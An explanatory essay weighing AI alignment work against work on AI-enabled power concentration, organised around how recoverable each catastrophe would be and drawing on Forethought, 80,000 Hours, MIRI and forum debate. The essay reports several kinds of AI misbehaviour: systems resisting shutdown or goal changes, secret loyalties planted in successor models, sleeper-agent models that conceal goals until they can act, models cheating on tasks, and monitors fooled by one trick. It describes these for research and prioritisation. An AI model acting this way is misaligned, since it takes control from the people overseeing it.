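# Recoverability and the choice between AI alignment work and work against AI-enabled power concentration

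## The failures being compared and what it means to recover from them

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence, recoverability is the chance that people regain control after a catastrophe and save most of the value that the future could have held. A country may outlast its dictator, and a population may rebuild after an epidemic, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. Researchers disagree about how recoverable the disasters that advanced AI might cause would be.

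The disagreement affects how people who want to prevent these disasters should spend their limited time and money. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Others try to stop small groups from using AI to dominate everyone else, or to keep dangerous tools away from people who would use them to kill. If rogue AI systems would rule forever but an AI-backed dictator would fall within a generation, that is a reason to put alignment first. That reason would not apply if the dictator would last just as long.

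### Four failures

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing goals nobody gave them gain lasting control over humanity's future. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the stock example of a system that works at cross purposes to humanity because its long-run goal is a world with a great many paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish.

In power concentration, a small group of people uses AI to gain vast, unchecked power over everyone else. They may not need a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, described such a case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers. In her scenario, elections continue, the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, and voters go along because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment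 and shape what everyone else believes.

Human takeover is the extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a country or the world. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a route that begins inside an AI company. The chief executive replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to give the next generation of systems a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve his interests. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually an army deploys robots controlled by successors of these systems. The robots pass the army's security tests and then carry out a coup.

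Even a successful coup might leave a good deal of power elsewhere. In *Extreme power concentration*, her 2025 guide for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. People who seized one government could still be far from deciding the future, though Forethought thinks they might be close if that government leads the world in AI.

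Misuse means people causing large-scale harm with AI that works as instructed, whether or not they seek to rule. This includes coups, but the separate term is needed for cases in which nobody seeks to rule. For example, a small group might use a model's help to make a biological weapon and then release it. The AI has done what its users asked, and the same governments remain in office afterwards.

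### What an AI takeover would take away

People use the word "takeover" for several different losses. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sorts them by the kind of power humans would lose. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and social ties. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

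A population could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society here, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The systems might leave Earth alone because they care a little about humans, or because humans have weapons destructive enough that taking it wouldn't be worthwhile. Nobody need go hungry or take orders from a machine, but humans would have lost their say in almost everything that happens from then on.

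Bales also challenges the inference from "AI systems become powerful" to "humans become powerless". Writers on AI takeover usually use "power" to mean the capacity to get things done, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and also makes other people more capable. Only gains in power over others always leave someone else with less power. The inference therefore needs a further argument, and Bales offers two.

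AI systems might want control over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. This reasoning applies only to systems of middling ability, in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. Weaker systems could not overpower humans, and much stronger ones would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Bales allows that people's loss of control might be temporary, since a system might dominate them only while they threaten it.

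The other argument does not depend on such a zone. The systems might take resources that people cannot do without, whether or not people are useful or dangerous to them. How much they take depends on the scope of their goals. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could use nearly any resource, including the world's farmland, while one whose only goal is to advise on a single transaction within the next minute has no use for farmland.

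That last point matters for recovery because unbounded goals give a system a lasting reason to make human losses permanent, which modest goals mostly do not. Bales considers the existing arguments that AI will have extreme goals and capabilities speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but he leaves open how likely radical disempowerment is.

### Who gives the orders

Christiano uses the term "intent alignment" for what alignment researchers are after, which is an AI that tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. Because the definition concerns motive, an intent-aligned system can still misread an instruction or lack the skill to carry it out. A value-aligned system acts on good or widely shared values and may refuse its operators. For example, it would decline to help a minister who wants to rig an election, while an intent-aligned system would try to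 help.

Intent alignment therefore describes a relation between a machine and a person, whoever that person is. As Nguyen (2026) writes in the opinion piece *Who May Command?*, "Human control is not the same as human freedom."

Forethought's illustrations show how an institution could fall into the gap without anyone planning a coup at the outset. In one, an army facing a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders. In another, an AI company trains its systems to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. So the systems will comply with legal but unethical requests, such as one to put secret loyalties into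 their successors.

Secret loyalties show clearly that intent alignment is relative to a particular person. A system that secretly serves a chief executive is intent-aligned with him but misaligned with the ministry that bought it. To the ministry, it would look much like a system that had accidentally picked up a strange goal in training.

Value alignment also leaves a gap, because somebody has to choose the values. 80,000 Hours expects that, once AI systems run the economy, the government and the military, the goals built into them will be the main force shaping the future. If a few people wrote those goals, they would hold enormous power even if they never gave another order. Widely shared values can also differ from good ones, as the past acceptance of slavery shows. People disagree about whether intent alignment, which leaves open who gives the commands, lowers or raises the total danger.

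### The ruler who only thinks he rules

Some cases fall between human and misaligned takeover. For example, a man who used AI to seize a country might sign decrees and believe that he governs, while his AI systems make the decisions.

Forethought describes one way a human coup could end in AI takeover. The plotter stages his coup with AI systems that only pretend to serve him, because their developers have failed to align them and don't know it. The coup succeeds for a time, but then the systems seize power themselves. According to CleanTechnica (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari worries that a paranoid dictator could hand unlimited power to a fallible AI, perhaps including the power to launch nuclear weapons. Harari also describes a democratic version, in which voters keep choosing a human president but the election is an empty ceremony because opaque systems make the decisions.

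Bales does not discuss the puppet ruler, but his account of disenfranchisement suggests a test. On that account, humanity is disenfranchised only when no human process plays a central role any more, and even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" count as such a process. The test is therefore whether this man's whims still make a difference. Suppose he ordered free elections. If the systems would organise them, he rules, even if he leaves most of the governing to them, and the case is a human takeover. If they would stall or ignore him, he is a figurehead and the systems are in control.

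The test gives an unclear answer when the systems would obey the order but make sure that the ruler never wants to give it. Bales considers AI systems that steer civilisation by shaping what humans believe and prefer. He does not class this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Here it is sensible to look at whose goals the steering serves. If nobody gave the systems those goals, the ruler's sincere satisfaction with his decrees does not make this a human takeover.

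The goals might also belong to some other human. In a scenario invented by 80,000 Hours, a council of officials and AI executives directs all American AI development, and every system it relies on runs on the architecture of one company, Apex, and subtly favours that company. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The AI systems have outmanoeuvred the president, but they serve Apex's interests, and its executives gradually entrench their power.

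These countries might all look the same to an ordinary observer, but their prospects differ a great deal. A ruler who actually controls his AI systems can relent or be persuaded by a rival, and he will eventually die. But if the ruler is only a figurehead, his death changes nothing because he never made the real decisions.

### Three meanings of "recover"

A person who calls a catastrophe recoverable may mean that humans survive it, that people can regain control, or that they can make up for the value they lost. People easily confuse these meanings, but some real and imagined catastrophes are recoverable in one sense and not in another.

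Survival is the weakest sense of recovery, because people could survive a takeover and never regain control. Forethought warns that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting, that a government of AI systems could hold to a dictator's values after his death, and that a regime that ruled the whole world would face no foreign enemy. This is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs that, once established, persists for a very long time despite attempts to change it. Everyone under a locked-in regime might live out a natural life, and so might their descendants. 80,000 Hours concedes that they might even be richer than the richest people today.

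Control can also return after irreparable harm. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and the regime's fall could not undo those deaths. An engineered pandemic separates the two senses of recovery even more sharply, because it could kill people without governments ever losing control.

What would make up for the lost value depends on who is judging. For victims and their families, later prosperity cannot make up for a murder. Someone who counts every generation to come may judge that four years of terror followed by centuries of freedom left most of the future's value intact. The definition of recoverability given at the outset takes this long-term view, as does the philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of existential risk, which Bales quotes. Bostrom's notion covers extinction and other events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential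 for desirable development. Taking the long-term view is a contestable moral choice. A person who gives more weight to those alive when disaster strikes will rank a deadly pandemic higher than someone who takes the long-term view would.

Bales's galaxy example, taken a little further, shows that people could regain control without recovering most of the future they had lost. Suppose people win back Earth from AI systems that have already claimed the stars. They would govern themselves again, but they would have only a tiny fraction of what they might have had.

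Conversely, a benevolent dictator could conceivably give humanity a splendid future but no say in it. 80,000 Hours doubts that this future would be as good as it could have been, because it would include fewer values and ways of life, and those in charge might never question their moral blind spots. Many philosophers would add that political powerlessness is bad in itself. If so, this future would not be a full recovery, however pleasant it was to live in.

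### Why recovery matters to priorities

A failure that people can correct does less harm than an otherwise equal failure that they cannot, because the damage eventually stops. If one of two equally cruel regimes would collapse after ten years and the other would last forever, preventing the permanent one would be worth far more, all else being equal.

All else is seldom equal. The permanent regime may be very unlikely and the ten-year one quite likely. Regimes that last equally long may also differ in how bad they are. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he calls rough, Davidson (2025) finds it plausible that a world under a human usurper would be worse than one under AI. Another hundred researchers may also accomplish little on a problem that already has thousands, or on one that nobody knows how to reduce. 80,000 Hours therefore considers a problem's scale,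 its neglectedness (how few people and how little money already go to it) and its solvability. Recoverability mainly affects scale, so a low chance of recovery cannot determine the ranking alone. Weighing it against the other factors takes some arithmetic and several contestable assumptions.

The effect of more alignment work depends on what that work involves. Alignment researchers design training methods meant to give a system the goals its developers intend. They test whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, and they examine models for hidden goals. Some also build ways to monitor and restrict systems whose goals nobody can yet verify.

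Work against power concentration combines engineering with the design of institutions. Forethought wants AI companies to add rules against assisting coups to the documents that describe how their models should behave, and to secure their systems against their own senior executives as well as outsiders. It wants governments to buy military AI from several independent providers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. 80,000 Hours adds stronger whistleblower protections and wider access to the best AI capabilities where that is safe. Both organisations also recommend auditing models for secret loyalties. This is similar to alignment researchers' search for concealed goals, since in both cases the auditor may not know at the start whether a person put the hidden aim there.

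## The case for putting misalignment first

People who put misalignment first usually argue that preventing a misaligned takeover saves more of the future than preventing a human one, because later generations could correct human rule but not AI rule. They reason that human rulers grow old, depend on helpers and usually want other humans alive, while an AI that takes control keeps working to hold it. Many also argue that alignment work should come earlier because humanity may get only one attempt at aligning a very powerful system, and until someone succeeds, even a would-be dictator cannot rely on such a system.

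### Why an AI would keep control

*Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, an article in AISafety.info's online introduction to AI safety, contrasts AI takeover with pandemics, environmental disasters and nuclear wars, which could kill billions of people but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. AI systems that had taken over for their own long-term purposes would remain and keep reshaping the world to suit those purposes.

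The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied alignment for two decades, explains in its 2025 essay *The Problem* why such systems would not give up control. The essay argues that a system able to finish long and difficult tasks must keep steering towards an outcome when things go wrong, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent blocks one of its plans and it finds another. If a system pursued a goal in the wider world this way, a person trying to switch it off would be an obstacle. So would a person trying to change its goal, because a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one. Resources and influence help with almost any goal, so the system would also have reason to gather them.

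All of these reasons still apply once the system is in power. Even then, people would pose some threat, since they might build a second superintelligence (an AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity) with different goals.

One objection to this premise is Bales's point that only some goals give a system a reason to keep control forever. AISafety.info calls permanent control an inherent feature of takeover by an AI with long-term purposes, but that is close to true by definition and doesn't establish whether AI systems will have such purposes. MIRI argues that companies are trying to build systems that pursue long projects tenaciously, because such systems are worth a lot of money. That makes persistent goals more likely, but a system could work persistently on a ten-year engineering project without having any goal for what happens in a thousand years.

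The premise also supports less than it first seems to, because an AI that faithfully served a dictator would be just as persistent on his behalf. The contrast between AI rule and human rule therefore depends on the human ruler's weaknesses.

### What limits human rulers

Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died of natural causes, as Hutchinson notes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). Rulers have also needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Hutchinson observes that humans tend to have goals that other living humans are useful for, while an AI with alien goals might have no use for people. If she is right, a human takeover would at least leave people who could someday reform the regime or overthrow it.

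Advanced AI threatens each of these limits. Hutchinson herself says it could plausibly make a ruler immortal, perhaps by copying his mind onto a computer, and 80,000 Hours expects machines to replace the helpers. The wish to have other people around might remain, but subjects with no means of resisting cannot correct anything. It is also not clear that humanity would survive only under human rule. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson's post, thinks humanity would probably survive a misaligned takeover too.

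Even if human rule were easier to undo than AI rule, it might be worse while it lasted. Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would, because people fall far short of those standards and current models are already nicer, more patient and more honest. A commenter on Davidson's note replied that several people, some of them at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

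A stronger reply in the discussion of Davidson's note is that AI systems that seize power could be worse on average than humans who do, even if AI values are better than human values on average. AI values might vary much more, from saintly to utterly alien. The saintly systems would not seize power, so those that did would come mostly from the bad end of the range, which could be worse than anything found among humans because the range is so wide.

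This reply depends on two guesses. One is that AI values vary more than human values, which nobody has measured. The other is that selection for bad character does less damage on the human side, although people who stage coups are not a random sample either. The reply weakens Davidson's argument without establishing the opposite conclusion.

### One attempt

MIRI bases its case for urgency on how developers make AI systems. Engineers train a modern system by rewarding good behaviour rather than writing goals into it, and they poorly understand the internal machinery that results. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but gave humans a taste for sweet and fatty food instead of a wish for descendants. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. On this view, training gives AI systems goals that match the developers'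 wishes in familiar conditions but depart from them once the systems become powerful.

Developers currently fix bad behaviour by watching it happen and trying again. MIRI argues that they cannot do this with a superintelligence, because nobody would survive the most important failure to learn from it. Testing beforehand would help less than it does elsewhere, because a system with no real chance of taking over has reason to behave well until it gets one. A commenter on the essay compared the problem to launching a satellite whose test and flight modes run substantially different software, when the law allows engineers to test only the test mode.

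Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reviewed the essay for MIRI, defended the argument in the same discussion with a story about a city that raises a dragon. Its keepers can learn a great deal while the dragon is small, but on the day it becomes strong enough to burn the city, they must rely on lessons from a time when it could not. The problem remains even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up, or if there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners.

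Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, agreed that nobody can remove all the risk from that step. But he denied that it will probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He argued that the outcome depends on the gap between the point at which AI systems start plotting against people and the point at which they could win. If they start plotting well before they could win, researchers can study weak plotters and try out remedies. If they start well after, researchers will have had very capable systems that were not plotting and could help them. Researchers miss both opportunities only if the two points are close together.

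Yudkowsky replied with invented numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Researchers notice early signs of twelve, foresee another six, and miss the remaining six. If a third of their solutions fail because of those six, everyone dies. Another participant objected that good safeguards overlap. If any one of several monitors can trigger a shutdown, two thirds of them working would be plenty. That objection is fair if the monitors fail for unrelated reasons, but much weaker if a system clever enough to fool one monitor can fool the rest by the same trick.

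Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, described how a second chance might arise. Developers would align AI systems that are somewhat better than the top human researchers but far from godlike, then assign a fifth of the systems' labour to making their successors safe. By his rough estimate, two months of this would equal about eight years of work by 10,000 top experts. He also estimated a chance of perhaps 40% that such systems would be plotting against their developers if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. A contributor to MIRI's essay objected that the scenario assumes aligned systems at the outset. This is true, but the scenario also makes the first task smaller, because people would have to align only the systems that do the research and could leave aligning superintelligence to those systems.

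The argument that misalignment should come first because we get only one attempt at preventing it depends on human power grabs allowing more than one. Countries have learned from past coups, and have written constitutions to prevent new ones. But if a ruler backed by AI could entrench himself permanently, there would be only one attempt at stopping him too.

### Who would control an aligned system

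The rest of the argument from order is that a misaligned superintelligence would kill the usurper too. MIRI argues in its essay that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whether a company or an army built it, in a democracy or a dictatorship. Its builders would not possess it in any useful sense; in MIRI's words, "the ASI has you". MIRI therefore rejects the idea that it would be enough for the "right" people to build it before the "wrong" ones.

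This would apply to Forethought's plotter, whose supposedly loyal systems overthrow him after his coup. He would also need more than literal obedience. A dictator who orders his systems to end unrest in the capital would be dismayed if they did it by emptying the city. To serve him well, the systems would have to judge what he would object to or later regret. Teaching them to do that for one man is a large part of the alignment problem.

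MIRI does not discuss in the essay who should command a superintelligence that worked, but several readers took up the question of power. Roko Mijic argued that centralising AI in the name of safety would make tyranny easier, and might lock humanity into a police state run by a "21st Century Stalin" who had promised protection from bad AIs. He preferred open development and strict limits on government, with competing AI firms and ordinary property law restraining any dangerous system.

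One commenter replied that copies of the same misaligned model would share goals, and so would have much less reason than human firms to compete with one another. Another thought that property law would not protect most people even if the machines obeyed it, because firms much smarter than their customers could take nearly everything through advertising, small print and lobbying. When this commenter added that existing elites might use AI to do the same, someone pointed out that the discussion had shifted from AI against humanity to power concentration.

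*Alignment is not all you need* objects to the argument from order. It describes a world that has prevented accidents and common misuse, solved alignment and agreed to deploy only intent-aligned systems. Whoever controlled those systems would still control nearly all of the world's productive capacity. Solving alignment would then remove what had kept usurpers from using superintelligence. If that happened quickly, there might be little time to build institutions to restrain them, and people who had planned to work on power concentration after alignment could start too late.

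Would-be rulers may not need to wait for superintelligence, either. The coup in Forethought's robot army scenario requires machines that pass security tests and then obey the coup's leader. Alignment methods that would fail on a superintelligence might be good enough for that. The argument from order is therefore strong when someone hopes to rule the world through a superintelligence, but much weaker when someone wants to seize a country with less capable systems.

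### Hutchinson's partial change of mind

Michelle Hutchinson calls herself a longtermist, meaning roughly that she gives great moral weight to people who will live in the far future. In a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she asks why longtermists now worry so much about dangers that would not kill everyone, especially extreme power concentration. She says that ten years ago they focused mostly on preventing extinction.

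Hutchinson thinks there was a good reason for the old ranking. The effects of most actions fade, often within years and almost always over millennia, so it is very hard to affect the distant future on purpose. Extinction looks like an exception because it is final. Many longtermists think a misaligned AI is by far the most likely cause, since humanity could survive most shocks, but an AI might try to eliminate humans if they were in its way. Hutchinson accepts that some measures reduce both kinds of danger, such as a pause in AI development or better protection for whistleblowers. But she thinks people still have to choose whether to work mainly on misaligned AI or on misuse by humans.

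She then describes three changes in the world that weaken this ranking:

- **Alignment looks more promising.** Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Today's models usually work out what a person wants from a short, vague request, and when they go wrong, their aims are often easy to understand, as when a model cheats in order to complete a task. More people also work on alignment now, so one more may add less.
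- **AI progress has been continuous and fairly fast.** A leap to superintelligence within days would leave nobody time to plan how to control it, and very slow progress would let governments adapt. At the actual pace, a few people may have time to plan a power grab before institutions can respond.
- **American government is in worse shape than she might have expected.** She considers the federal government unusually hostile to AI safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers. She is less convinced that AI company leaders are hungrier for power than she would have predicted.

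Hutchinson finds these good reasons for some change in priorities. She is still unsure that human power concentration and AI takeover are comparable, and she suspects that part of the shift among longtermists has other causes. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made leading figures' pursuit of power vivid, though much of it was foreseeable. American politics has become more tribal, which makes defending democracy feel urgent. The coalition concerned about AI now includes many people who care little about the very distant future and find power concentration more plausible than extinction, which gives longtermists a perhaps unconscious incentive to emphasise power concentration.

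She also doubts her own sense that people cannot shape the far future, because it comes from a world without superintelligence and may be a poor guide to one with it. She thinks it is too simple to treat extinction as certain lock-in and political change as no lock-in at all. If humans avoided extinction this decade but died out a few decades later, saving them would have had no lasting effect.

Ben Millwood pressed that last point in a comment. Preventing extinction now shapes the distant future only if the risk later becomes very low and stays low. People who expect this often argue that space settlement would spread humanity too widely for one disaster to reach everyone. But that spread might also preserve ideas and social structures. Millwood granted that someone could still reasonably regard extinction as special. Another commenter, Bella, suggested that a dictator trying to stay in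 power might hand more control to AI, which would make a misaligned takeover more likely.

Hutchinson ends undecided. She is inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than she used to, but she worries that she is deferring to a "general zeitgeist" whose reasoning she does not fully understand. Her doubts are consistent with the premise that AI rule would be harder to undo than human rule. The three changes she lists concern how likely each failure is and how much further work would achieve, and these can change how someone ranks the risks even if their beliefs about recovery stay the same.

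### From "irreversible" to "first"

Suppose a misaligned takeover and a human takeover would do equal harm if they lasted. Nobody could undo a misaligned takeover, but people would undo a human takeover half the time, early enough to save most of the future. Preventing a misaligned takeover is then worth about twice as much as preventing a human one. But if a year of work could lower the chance of human takeover by three percentage points, or the chance of misaligned takeover by one, the year would be better spent on preventing human takeover, even though a misaligned takeover would be permanent.

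The ranking could fail if misaligned takeover were very unlikely, because there would be little risk to remove. Mijic calls the essay's scenario nonsense because he expects rival AI firms and AI-backed governments to keep any one system from seizing everything. MIRI's research leadership, by contrast, puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Shlegeris criticises much of the essay but still puts the chance of AI takeover at about 35%. No one can check these estimates against a track record, and neither comes with a matching estimate for human takeover. However, anyone who dismisses misalignment as improbable has to disagree with Shlegeris as well as MIRI.

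The ranking could also fail because further work achieves little. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could find an alignment method that would not kill everyone, and it thinks the problem could take several generations of researchers. If so, alignment research over the next few years has little chance of preventing the catastrophe. MIRI therefore asks governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to monitored sites and preparing to shut it down. MIRI's argument supports ranking misalignment first as a danger, but it is a much weaker reason to direct the next researcher or grant to technical alignment work.

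Optimism can weaken that claim too. One of MIRI's readers was about 70% confident that researchers already have the basic ideas needed for alignment. He thought much of the remaining difficulty lay in identifying the good ideas and combining them, and he saw a large gap between someone knowing the right approach and AI companies adopting it. If he is right, a person who could change how companies behave might do more good than another researcher looking for new techniques.

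An additional alignment researcher is most valuable if alignment is too hard for companies to solve in the ordinary course of business but easy enough to solve with a few years of effort. Greenblatt thinks the problem is roughly this hard. He doubts that the default course would produce AI systems safe enough to take over alignment research, but finds it plausible that modest extra effort would. Someone who agrees, and who also expects human rule to be easier to undo than AI rule, has good reason to put alignment research first, unless the same effort would reduce the danger of human takeover by much more.

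## The case that power concentration is neglected

People who want more work on power concentration usually accept that a misaligned AI takeover would be a disaster. But they argue that AI offers ambitious humans much the same route to power, and that hardly anyone is working to block it. If they are right, one more person could achieve more by working on power concentration than on alignment, even if a human takeover would be somewhat easier to undo.

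### Doing without supporters

In Forethought's report on coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that rulers have long needed soldiers, officials and workers. They ask what happens when AI systems surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack. In April 2025 they thought such systems were far beyond anything that existed, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought these systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

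A leader could act in the open. In one of their scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems will do much of the executive branch's work. He demands that the systems put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and journalists protest, but judges give way under pressure and the president replaces his staff anyway. He could then use the systems to watch his opponents and censor the press, without needing robot soldiers. Once secure, he could also replace the allies who had helped him.

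Loyalty can also be secret, as with the chief executive whose AI systems pass a hidden allegiance to their successors. He would need to corrupt only a few systems, because a whole AI workforce can descend from them. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal an objective until they can act on it. Hadshar points out in her guide for 80,000 Hours that the hidden objectives trained so far are basic and easy to detect, but she would not count on detection. A company far ahead of everyone else might have systems too advanced for outsiders to inspect, or might not give auditors enough access.

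A few people might also keep the strongest systems to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if the software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Each copy could do at least a month's thinking in a day. Once such systems could do AI research better than people, the leading company might pull far ahead of its rivals, and its chief executive could claim sole access on security grounds. The systems could then design weapons without human engineers who might raise the alarm, or hack robots the army already owns.

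A coup plotter would not need to defeat the whole army. 80,000 Hours cites coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win because everyone else has to coordinate to stop them, and units that are frightened or unsure what is happening often stay put. An AI adviser skilled in strategy and persuasion could help the plotter keep those units confused.

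The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, gives an estimated 10% likelihood of such coups over the next 30 years. That is well below Shlegeris's 35% for AI takeover, but the two estimates are for different events, and a coup in one country might never reach the rest of the world.

### The parallel with misaligned takeover

Davidson has pointed out that the basic story of an AI-enabled coup closely matches the basic story of an AI takeover. With one step added for concealment, the two look like this:

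| Step | Misaligned takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers build superhuman AI | Developers build superhuman AI |
| Control | The systems have goals nobody gave them and seek power | A small group controls the systems and seeks power |
| Concealment | The systems behave well until they can win | The systems may hide their loyalty until the group can win |
| Seizure | The systems take power for themselves | The systems take power for the group |

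Anyone who believes that AI systems could overpower humanity on their own cannot easily dismiss as science fiction the idea that a person could use them to do the same. This would not require more capable AI, and might require less capable AI, because a president or chief executive already has money, legal authority and access to the systems, which a rogue AI would have to obtain.

The stories differ most at the control step. A misaligned takeover begins with an engineering failure that nearly everyone involved wants to avoid, while a human takeover begins with someone who wants to rule and whose colleagues, courts and rivals fail to stop him. Experiments on how training shapes an AI system's goals are therefore useful evidence about misaligned takeovers, but political history is a better guide to human ones. A researcher who becomes more optimistic about training has reason to worry less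 about misaligned AI, but very little reason to worry less about people using AI to seize power.

### Routes that need no coup

80,000 Hours is concerned about more than coups. Large projects have always required many people, and their leaders have had to persuade those people that the project was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. An organisation with an AI workforce could do as much while having to persuade almost nobody.

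Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented workers pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid most of the tax, this reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but the economy could change so quickly between them that voters would have little influence.

One country or company might outgrow everyone else. If it started with more than half of the world's output, kept its monopoly on advanced AI and kept growing faster than its rivals, it could in theory end up with over 99% of all resources. Hadshar thinks several complications make this less likely. For example, the leader would have to give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

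Most people would lose from all this and would have good reason to resist if they noticed. Hadshar worries that AI advisers could subtly favour the companies that built them, or that lobbyists could use AI to tailor an appeal to each member of Congress. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing her guide, she suggests that this danger may have an early point of no return, because people who can no longer work out what is going on will probably lose every other contest too. Yet she found surprisingly little analysis of how this would happen.

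Hadshar also reports that people in the field disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Some fear a company boss and others a head of state. Some think economic forces could concentrate power without anyone seeking it, and some would worry about a ruling class of thousands as well as a single dictator. Measures against one of these dangers may do nothing about another, so fewer people work on any particular version of the problem than in the field as a whole.

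### Whether a human ruler would be worse

Davidson expects the average AI system to be kinder than the average person because of how developers train models. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and people still benefit from both. Developers reward models for being kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than a society can its members.

Davidson's argument depends on comparing the kind of human who would seize the world with the kind of AI that would, rather than average people with average AI systems. An AI's takeover is evidence that its values are bad, because it shows that some of the training failed. In his note, Davidson himself raises the objection that AI values might vary more than human ones, and he accepts that this makes AI takeover look worse.

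Davidson asks which part of the training failed. Developers try to give a system good aims and to make it accept human correction, a property called corrigibility. An AI that took over would clearly have failed at corrigibility, but it might still have decent aims and believe it could serve them better by ruling. Davidson therefore treats a takeover as strong evidence that the system is uncooperative, but only moderate evidence that it would use the future badly.

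This answer works only if the two kinds of training can fail separately. If MIRI is right that trained goals go astray once systems become powerful, the good aims would fail too. Davidson thinks AI systems will probably pursue recognisable and broadly good goals, because humans and machines tend to learn the same high-level concepts. But a system can learn a concept without pursuing it, so he also has to assume that developers will largely succeed in making systems pursue the right ones.

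He suspects that a human who successfully seized power would tend to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Humans can also want other people to suffer, out of sadism or revenge, while an AI with strange goals would more likely be indifferent. But much human cruelty serves a purpose. A dictator who already has complete security and enormous wealth has less need to torture anyone, and might behave better than he did while gaining power.

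A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* took this optimism further, arguing that most people soon run out of selfish uses for wealth, so a ruler who controlled whole galaxies might use nearly all of them altruistically even if he were only slightly altruistic. The argument is plausible for an ordinary person, but less reassuring about a fanatic or someone who would use every planet to glorify himself.

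Davidson also thinks an AI able to take over the world would avoid some disastrous mistakes a human might make, such as mishandling threats from rivals. He concedes that a human who followed AI advice could avoid them equally well, so this argument counts only against a ruler who ignores that advice.

Davidson doubts his view mainly because developers may increasingly train systems on automated tasks, such as writing software, in which a program scores the result and nobody checks whether the system was kind. That could produce a drive to make progress and use resources efficiently, and a system with such drives might spend much of the future on things of no value to people. Davidson expects that it would still care somewhat about being helpful and honest, and would create a good deal of value. On balance, he leans towards thinking AI takeover is the less bad of the two.

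Current models' good behavior is weak evidence for this conclusion, just as a politician's conduct in opposition is weak evidence of how he would behave as dictator. The note's claims about human usurpers have stronger evidence because history has many examples of them.

Davidson compares how much would be lost if a human or an AI won lasting control of the future, based on what each would do with it. He does not argue that the human would keep control for longer, so he could be right about the two rulers while Hutchinson is right that human regimes are easier to end. A vicious dictatorship that collapses after 30 years could do less damage to the long-term future than a mild AI regime that never ends. The case for preventing coups does not depend on Davidson's comparison, since he thinks it would be strong even if human takeover were a tenth as bad, because so few people work on prevention.

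### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours places extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though it still ranks AI systems that seek power for themselves first. Hadshar knows of only "a few dozen people" working on AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who work on it full time. She finds it hard to judge how solvable the problem is because so few people have tried to solve it.

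One objection her guide lists is that concentrated power could reduce other risks. A sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, fewer people could get help with biological weapons, and a coup might even prevent an AI takeover by ending the race. Hadshar replies that there are other ways to manage these risks, and that the struggle to become the sole power could make everyone more reckless. She considers the overall effect on other AI risks unclear. Her reply is persuasive about the transition, but she says less about a world in which somebody has already become the sole power.

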